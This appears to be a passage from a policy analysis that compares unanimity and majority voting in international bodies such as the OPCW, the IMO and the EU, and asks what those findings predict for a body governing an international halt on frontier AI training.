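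The outvoted states were angry, but those most affected did not leave. Russia compared the OPCW to a sinking ship (Newstalk, *Russia has compared the global chemical weapons watchdog to a sinking ship*, 2018). The dispute continued at two meetings in November 2018. Members failed to agree on a final document at a conference to review the convention, but at their regular annual conference they moved ahead with money for the new team (Sanders-Zakre, *Covering the CWC Conference of States Parties and 4th Review Conference*, 2018). The review conference sought a text that all could accept, whereas the annual conference could settle the budget by a vote. The members were the same, and the results again differed as the rules would predict.

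Russia, China and Syria were still members in April 2021, when they lost another vote. After the team had blamed Syrian forces for several attacks, the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organization by 87 votes to 15, with 34 abstentions. Negotiators had first failed to reach consensus, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. Opposition had fallen from 24 states in the earlier vote to 15, perhaps because the team's findings persuaded some governments or because the second vote concerned only Syria.

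Russia may have stayed because the 2018 decision did not require it to give up weapons or money that mattered to it. It might have responded differently to one that did.

### Counting silence as consent at the IMO

The IMO sped up its decisions without making them easier to adopt. Under its older procedure, an amendment took effect only if two-thirds of the parties ratified it, and no amendment to the 1960 convention on safety at sea received enough ratifications.

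The presumption of consent that the IMO introduced in 1972 is called tacit acceptance. Under MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, governments that adopt a technical amendment set an acceptance date at least ten months ahead. The parties accept the amendment on that date unless a third of them object or the objectors own at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The amendment takes effect six months later, so the process can take as little as 16 months. DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025) estimates that an amendment adopted in October 2026 could enter into force on 1 March 2028 at the earliest, which fits this timetable.

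Tacit acceptance helps amendments take effect by counting states that do not reply as accepting. Suppose a convention has 100 parties with equal fleets, and after the vote 50 ratify an amendment, 10 object and 40 never reply. Under the older procedure the amendment fails, because it needs 67 ratifications. Under tacit acceptance it takes effect, because it would take 34 objections to stop it. If 40 parties objected, the amendment would fail under both procedures.

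Tacit acceptance therefore removes delays caused by inattention or slow parliaments, but does little about strong opposition. Its effect is unusually easy to study because the majority needed to adopt an amendment stays the same. However, the evidence is still only a before-and-after comparison, and governments use the procedure mainly for technical rules, which they have less reason to fight over.

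### A majority for delay

In 2025 the IMO tried to use the same procedure for a much more controversial measure, the Net-Zero Framework. It would limit the greenhouse gases from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceeded the limits. The IMO's environment committee approved the draft in April by 63 votes to 16 and planned to adopt it in October.

At the October session, the governments voted 57 to 49 to postpone the decision for a year, according to *Discussions on adoption of Net-Zero Framework adjourned to 2026* (2025). Offshore Energy (2025) reports that Singapore proposed the delay and Saudi Arabia called for the vote. The postponement also held up a plan to reduce air pollution from ships in the North-East Atlantic, according to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* (2025).

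Postponing the framework needed only a simple majority, whereas adopting it as an amendment to MARPOL needed two-thirds of the parties voting. If the same 106 governments had voted on adoption, 71 would have had to support it, and only 49 had voted against the delay. Offshore Energy writes that a clear majority supported the framework, while *Net-zero framework adoption postponed* (Atchison, 2025) reports that neither side could be sure of winning. These accounts may both be right, because a clear majority can fall short of two-thirds.

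The United States had threatened trade and port restrictions against countries that supported the framework, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). The opponents also wanted to require explicit rather than tacit acceptance if the framework passed, which would have let governments delay it by not ratifying it.

Under unanimity, the United States or Saudi Arabia could have blocked the draft alone, without threats, and the 16 votes against it in April would have been more than enough to defeat it. Majority voting made blocking harder but did not prevent it, because the opponents found the 57 votes they needed.

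After the October vote, IMO (2025) announced that governments would keep working towards consensus and resume the session in a year, but they did not resume it. The committee met from 30 November to 4 December 2026, and Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026) reports that on the first day the IMO gave the time reserved for the adoption vote to ordinary discussion. By then, several delegations were arguing that MARPOL did not allow mandatory payments.

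By the end of the week the governments had agreed on the outline of a weaker plan. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains that the plan replaces the framework's two levels of emissions targets with a single one, which would split into two at an unspecified date. Companies that missed their targets could invest in clean shipping projects and keep the returns, instead of paying into a common fund as they would have under the original framework. The rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than first planned. Negotiations on the new text will resume in April 2027.

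Disagreement seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the voting rule by then. The World Resources Institute (2026), in *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs*, reports that most countries still backed the core of the framework and attributes the delay to a handful of countries. But the governments did not test whether they had a two-thirds majority. *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (Gao, 2026) reports IMO Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez's argument that forcing a vote at the expense of unity could make it harder to write the detailed guidelines and carry out the rules. His argument is reasonable, since the countries whose flags ships sail under would have to enforce the rules. However, not holding a vote gave the opponents much of the power of a veto, which they did not formally have.

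### Why famous deadlocks mislead

The Conference on Disarmament is famous because it is deadlocked. Committees that use consensus to agree on radio frequencies or postal forms attract little attention, even if they have worked well for decades. Examples of consensus drawn from the news will therefore be mostly failures.

If 50 organizations decided by consensus and 50 by majority, and five of each kind were deadlocked, the deadlock rate would be 10% under both rules. But a single state blocking a decision makes a simpler news story than a majority that never formed. If journalists covered all five deadlocks under consensus and only one under majority rule, readers would conclude that consensus was five times as likely to fail.

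Advocates of reform can make the same mistake. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Qualified majority voting in EU foreign policy* (2023) refers to "high-profile instances" that cast doubt on the EU's ability to act quickly. Such cases show that unanimity can obstruct a decision, but not how often it does.

Relying on famous vetoes also creates an opposite bias, because it leaves out proposals that diplomats weakened or dropped in advance. The two biases may not cancel out, and nobody can tell which is larger without the full list of proposals.

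The test ban and chemical weapons disputes each came up under two voting rules, so a researcher can compare the outcomes without knowing how common such disputes are. But they are not a fair sample, which would include every organization of a certain type, or every proposal in a certain period, regardless of outcome. They became well known partly because the second attempt succeeded. Disputes that failed under both rules would be harder to find, so these comparisons may exaggerate how much a change of rule usually achieves.

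### Ways around a veto

When one government blocks a decision, the others can sometimes get around the veto by taking the matter to another body that has authority over the same subject and a more permissive voting rule. This worked when the test ban was submitted to the General Assembly and when the chemical weapons dispute was moved to the OPCW. Outvoted states can also try another body. After the December 2026 shipping talks, Tuvalu's foreign minister said that island nations were willing to take their case elsewhere, for instance to the International Court of Justice, according to Carbon Brief.

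In the EU, the simplest way to overcome a veto is pressure. In December 2023 Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, left the room for a "coffee break" while the other leaders agreed to open membership talks with Ukraine. FIIA, a Finnish foreign policy institute, reports that important member states have repeatedly persuaded Hungary to withdraw a veto by pushing back forcefully. But it considers such tactics unsustainable on their own, because states have too many opportunities to threaten vetoes for pressure to overcome every threat.

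*The prohibition on veto use*, an Oxford thesis on EU sanctions, argues that governments often accept sanctions they would prefer to block because they expect other governments to punish them for using a veto. This resembles the shadow of the vote, except that governments fear punishment rather than being outvoted. If the argument is right, a formal veto is less useful to a government that depends on its partners.

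The EU's enhanced cooperation procedure also lets some members act together when the EU as a whole cannot agree within a reasonable period (Council of the EU, *Enhanced cooperation*, 2026). This suits policies that work with partial membership, but it is less useful if a country that stays out can undermine the policy, for example by trading with a state under sanctions.

Governments sometimes find a different legal basis, as the Council did with tariffs in the 1970s. The EU's freeze on Russian state assets used to lapse every six months unless all members renewed it, so any one government could have ended it. In December 2025 the EU replaced these renewals with a long-term arrangement, and Hungary lost the ability to end the freeze by refusing to renew it. IEP Bocconi's *The European Council That Quietly Ended the Era of the National Veto* attributes the change to Hungary and its allies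 choosing not to object. But Daily News Hungary's *Orbán sidelined* reports that Hungary considered the move illegal, because foreign policy decisions require unanimity, and might challenge it in court.

The EU can also suspend a member's voting rights under Article 7 of its treaty if the member seriously and persistently breaches the EU's values. All the other members must agree that a breach exists, so two governments under suspicion can protect each other. The EU began the procedure against Poland in 2017 and closed it in 2024, and it began another against Hungary in 2018. It has never suspended a member's voting rights.

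In October 2026 the European Commission proposed safeguard clauses for future member states, with a broader scope and lower thresholds than Article 7. In *Preparing for a Wider (But More Unequal) Union*, Spieker (2026) objects that this would violate the equality of member states. The clauses would also not affect the vetoes of the 27 current members.

Some vetoes are easier to remove because no treaty requires them. Nikolaos Tzifakis points out in BiEPAG's *How to Overcome the Veto?* (2026) that the EU treaties do not require unanimity at the intermediate stages of membership talks. That requirement comes only from the negotiating frameworks governments adopt for each candidate. Hungary's veto over the last two blocks of Ukraine's talks therefore comes from a practice the governments chose.

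## What the findings predict for a body governing an AI halt

Governments have not agreed on an AI halt, so they could still give it almost any voting rule. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, at a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year. He suggested starting with safety measures, testing and basic requirements for oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). His proposal falls well short of a halt and does not include a voting rule.

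Some governments want less than a halt. Garekar's *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (2026) reports that Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed the convention in September but considered it too late to ask for a pause. The same month, President Trump brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). The detailed rules for a halt come from researchers.

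### Decision rules in the published drafts

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a treaty to stop dangerous AI development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe, published a much longer draft in November 2025. That draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would ban any training run that uses more than 10^24 computing operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

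An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with only the United States and China as members at first. Other countries could join the agreement without joining the Council. A technical body under a Director-General would track AI chips and monitor training. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes the Council's rule as "unanimous consensus", so each Council member has a veto.

| Decision | Who decides | If one Council member objects |
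|---|---|---|
| Emergency change to a limit | Director-General | The change lapses within 30 days |
| Routine change to a technical definition | Technical body | The change fails |
| Approving a run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations | US and Chinese inspectors | The run cannot start |
| Pausing a run in progress | Technical body | The run can continue |
| Short-notice inspection of a suspected site | Council | No inspection takes place |
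| Finding a violation | Council | The Council imposes no penalty |
| Amending the agreement | Council | The agreement stays as it is |

The draft has no separate vote on lifting the halt, so lifting it would presumably require an amendment. Scher and colleagues keep the Council small so that fewer governments have to agree before the rules can change. They also expect the consensus rule to protect the halt from short-term pressure to weaken it.

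A routine change by the technical body stands unless a Council member vetoes it, much like tacit acceptance at the IMO. But an emergency change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it, so a member can undo the most urgent decisions by doing nothing.

The draft makes no exception for a Council member under suspicion, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own data centers or a finding that it had broken the agreement. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this by letting countries act alone. The technical body must share all its information with both powers, which also run their own intelligence operations. A country with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence may take "Protective Actions", from cyber sabotage to military strikes on AI hardware.

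The Council reviews these actions only afterwards, and a Council member could veto a finding against its own strike. Enforcement could therefore be fast even though the Council can act only by consensus. But a government whose request for an inspection failed might have to choose between tolerating a suspected violation and attacking a nuclear power.

Governments would also have to decide when the halt should end. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and the ozone layer, and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Finke proposes that NATO's members and China sign a five-year treaty limiting computing power. During those five years, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limit. If the signatories could not agree on the conditions, they could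 extend the halt by two years or end it. If unanimous agreement seemed too unlikely, the treaty could name a smaller group whose consent would be enough.

Finke does not say what happens if the signatories agree on neither an extension nor an end. The five-year term suggests the halt would lapse, whereas MIRI's agreement has no end date.

Some proposals let experts decide when a halt begins. In Existential Risk Observatory's *New AI safety treaty paper out*, a pause begins when AI safety institutes judge the risks unacceptable. In *Idea*, MacAskill (2026) proposes that once a panel of experts confirms that AI progress has crossed a defined threshold, the United States should pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention.

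Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes weighted voting in a joint project to build AI with human-level general abilities. The project's members would ban frontier training everywhere else. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to pass most decisions alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. The United States could therefore block any decision, and any four founders could together block a major one.

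### What a veto would protect

If a halt has no end date, a veto over lifting it helps to preserve it. A veto over enforcement or tighter limits weakens the halt, because a blocked decision leaves a violation unpunished or an outdated limit in force. The table gives the likely effects for a halt with no end date.

| Decision | If each member has a veto | If a majority can decide | Closest evidence | Strength |
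|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imposing a halt | Slow and easy to block | Faster adoption, but important states may stay out | Treaties on nuclear tests and nuclear weapons | Fairly strong on adoption, weak on participation |
| Adjusting its limits | One state can keep an outdated limit | Faster, mainly when few states object | EU legislation and the study of 30 organizations | Moderate on direction, weak on size |
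| Dealing with a violation | The accused or an ally can block action | A finding is more likely, but compliance is uncertain | Disputes over chemical weapons in Syria | Moderate on findings, weak on compliance |
| Lifting the halt | The halt lasts longer, even if it is no longer needed | The halt ends sooner, perhaps too soon | Voting theory and bargaining experiments | Strong in theory, weak for real governments |

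A majority of states could adopt the text of an AI halt treaty but could not make the others join, because a treaty binds only the states that accept it. For example, the UN General Assembly adopted the nuclear test ban treaty over India's objection, but India never ratified it.

Talks on autonomous weapons ran into a similar problem in November 2026. *UN Robot Arms Talks Collapse, No Binding Treaty Until 2028* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 100 countries wanted binding rules, while Russia, the United States and Israel opposed them. The countries agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028. A majority vote might have produced a treaty, but probably without the states whose weapons mattered most. MIRI's approach of starting with the United States and China avoids a long negotiation among states with little frontier AI, but it fails if either country refuses.

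Letting experts trigger a halt could make it much faster, because governments would have consented in advance. The evidence on this is thin, because Sommerer and colleagues did not count the decisions that delegated bodies made on their own. A government could also dispute the experts' judgement once it had to stop its own companies.

**Adjusting the limits.** Delay matters more here than in most international lawmaking, because a fixed limit on computing power loosens in effect as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite a historical trend in which the computing power needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a limit of 10^24 operations would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10^23 after one year and 1.1 × 10^23 after two to keep the permitted level of capability the same. At that rate, a 30-day delay in lowering the limit would let developers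 get 9% more out of the same computing power, and a six-month delay would let them get 73% more.

To slow this trend, MIRI's draft restricts research on algorithms, so the rate under a halt could be lower. But a single breakthrough could equal several years of ordinary progress. A majority rule would probably help the body keep up, since majority voting was faster in nearly all the studies of EU legislation that found an effect. Those studies are less informative about a change that several powerful states oppose.

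Members could also end a halt by adjusting it. Finke notes that raising the limit far enough would amount to ending the agreement. If a body needed unanimity to lift the halt but only a majority to change its limits, a majority could raise the limit tenfold each year, from 10^24 to 10^26 operations in two years. Exemptions could have a similar effect. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body may allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology, unless a Council member vetoes them.

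A veto over every change would prevent this gradual loosening, but it would also prevent tightening. A body could apply different rules to raising and lowering the limit, although members might then argue about whether a technical change raises or lowers it.

**Dealing with a violation.** A vote on a violation differs from the others because the accused state and its allies may have votes. Russia vetoed the investigation of chemical attacks in Syria at the Security Council but could not stop the OPCW from taking it over.

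The OPCW vote only allowed investigators to name a culprit. An order to shut down a data center would require much more of a government, and these disputes provide no evidence that an outvoted great power would obey it. Majority rule could still prevent an accused government from blocking an official finding, which other governments could use to justify sanctions.

Excluding the accused state from the vote would help only if the remaining members were willing to act. In MIRI's initial two-member Council, exclusion would leave the accuser as the only voter.

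**Lifting the halt.** Some experimental evidence supports requiring broad agreement before ending a halt. In Agranov and colleagues' game, requiring unanimity made groups more willing to wait for a larger sum and did not lower their earnings. But governments, unlike the students who played, would disagree about how likely waiting was to bring a better result.

The conditions for lifting a halt also depend partly on judgement. Scher and colleagues suggest requiring several years of success in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. They also suggest requiring a consensus that the methods work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and an internationally monitored development project. A government that feared falling behind could always argue that one of these conditions remained unmet. Finke also expects companies to push in the other direction by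 trying to satisfy the formal conditions whether or not AI has become safer.

Mistakenly lifting the halt may be harder to correct than mistakenly keeping it. Once a developer has trained a dangerous system, stopping further training does not remove it. Governments would then have to control how people use the system, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. Keeping the halt too long also does harm, such as delaying medical advances, but members can vote again the next year.

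If a halt expires unless all members extend it, any one member can end it by refusing. The United States and Russia extended New START, their treaty limiting nuclear weapons, by five years shortly before it was due to expire, but it has since expired. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships, went further by letting one country's notice end the treaty for every member after a minimum period, and Japan gave that notice.

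### A vote by fifteen states

The arithmetic of voting shows how much the rule could matter for lifting a halt. Suppose that 15 states vote, and that each has a 10% chance of opposing, independently of the others. Under unanimity, lifting passes only if nobody opposes it, and the probability of that is 0.9^15, or about 21%. If 12 votes are enough, up to three states can oppose it:

| States opposed | Probability |
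|---|---|
| None | 20.6% |
| One | 34.3% |
| Two | 26.7% |
| Three | 12.9% |
| **Three or fewer** | **94.4%** |

The same calculation gives the chance of lifting the halt at other levels of opposition and under other rules:

| Each state's chance of opposing | All 15 votes needed | 12 votes needed | 10 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 21% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 30% | 0.5% | 30% | 72% |

When opposition is rare, dropping unanimity makes a very large difference, and the choice between then requiring 12 votes or 10 matters much less. At 30% opposition, that choice also matters a great deal.

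If the halt expires unless members renew it, and each state has a 10% chance of opposing renewal, the halt survives the vote 21% of the time under unanimity and 94% of the time if 12 votes are enough. Requiring unanimity therefore makes a temporary halt much more likely to lapse, but it also makes a permanent halt much harder to lift.

Repeated votes would also help the states that want to lift a permanent halt, because they need to win only once. If 12 votes are needed and each member has a 30% chance of voting against lifting the halt, those states would win at least one of five yearly votes about 83% of the time, assuming each vote is independent of earlier ones. Governments change their positions more slowly than this assumes, so the true figure would probably be lower.

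Real votes are also correlated, because allies share interests and intelligence. Suppose instead that the 15 states form three blocs of five, and that each bloc always votes together:

| Each bloc's chance of opposing | All 15 votes needed | 12 votes needed | 10 votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 73% | 73% | 97% |
| 30% | 34% | 34% | 78% |

If the 15 members vote as three blocs of five, a proposal to lift the halt passes much more often under unanimity than if they vote independently, because only three independent decisions have to favor it. A 12-vote rule then also requires all three blocs, since two blocs have only ten votes. Two organizations with the same written rule could therefore block proposals at very different rates, depending on whether their members vote in blocs.

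At least one state would almost certainly oppose lifting the halt. Suppose that in a body of 15 states, one always opposes lifting it and each of the others has a 10% chance of doing so. A proposal to lift the halt would never pass under unanimity, but it would pass about 84% of the time if it needed 12 votes and 99% of the time if it needed 10. In a real body, the views of a few particular states would matter more than the average level of opposition. These probabilities are invented, so they are not a basis for choosing how many votes to require.

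### Whether the evidence applies to AI

In MIRI's initial Council of the United States and China, unanimity and simple majority have the same effect, because a majority of two votes is both. The choice starts to matter when a third member joins and two can outvote one. Each country would have reason to reject a third member that usually sided with the other, so the Council might stay small or keep its vetoes as it grew.

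Hooghe and Marks's model predicts that organizations with three to six members will require unanimity in every area the two researchers measured, so there is little evidence on how such a small organization would perform under majority rule. The bargaining experiments used groups of three to seven players, but in the basic game none of them preferred the status quo.

A halt body would also make few decisions. Sommerer and colleagues found that pooling was associated with higher output across 30 organizations, but an average over hundreds of ordinary decisions is weak evidence about a single vote on whether to resume frontier training.

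**Rival powers.** Most of the speed estimates come from the EU, whose members are close allies in most respects. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) argues that an AI agreement could resemble a defensive alliance, and gives historical examples of enemies who joined forces against an urgent common threat. If the United States and China both believed that superintelligence threatened their survival, they might agree quickly despite their vetoes.

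That belief would have to last. Scher and colleagues write that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to accept a halt. A crisis could change this, but the two governments might later draw different conclusions from new safety research. The veto would matter most then, and evidence from when they agreed would be a poor guide to how the Council would handle disagreement.

**High stakes.** EU governments can accept losing a vote on farm prices because they expect to win other votes later. A vote to lift an AI halt could change the balance of military power, and later concessions might not make up for the loss. The possibility of being outvoted would then put less pressure on a government to compromise, particularly if it doubted the others would dare to outvote it.

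EU decisions took 4.8 times as long under unanimity as under majority voting, but this figure cannot be used to forecast how long a body governing an AI halt would take. No such body has made decisions by majority, so there is no average time to multiply by 4.8. The figure also comes mostly from farming and trade proposals, and other estimates for the EU are much smaller. Applying it to a halt would also assume that unanimity only delays decisions, when a determined government could block one indefinitely.

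Because AI changes quickly, an average delay that seems minor in the EU could seriously damage a halt. Most EU laws in these studies would have been nearly as useful if ministers had adopted them a few months later, but a new limit on AI training could be out of date by the time it took effect. Urgency could also speed up agreement, since governments that expected the current limit to fail would have more to lose by waiting. None of the studies measured which effect would be stronger.

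Majority rule works only if outvoted states stay and comply. Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found more withdrawals from organizations whose members can be outvoted, although the voting rule may not have been the cause. For an AI halt, the notice period for withdrawal would limit how long a majority could bind a frontier power against its will.

Finke recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, roughly the shortest time developers have taken to complete a frontier data center. This would let members respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up, but it would also let an outvoted member resume training within months. MIRI's draft requires 12 months' notice and makes a departing country give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. Other countries could still act against that country if it tried to build superintelligence. A great power could refuse to cooperate, so these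 terms depend on the others being willing to enforce them.

Chips could enforce some of the rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes AI chips that would accept new restrictions, or drop old ones, only after all the participating states or a large fraction of them had signed the change cryptographically. An outvoted government could not switch off the restrictions on its own. It could make chips without them, but this would give the other states time to respond.

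Such a system would be dangerous if one country secretly found a way around it. That country could train without limits and, if changes needed its signature, stop the others from removing the restrictions on their own chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* therefore concludes that an agreement in which chips only verify compliance would probably be more stable, because the other countries could abandon the limits as soon as they detected cheating.
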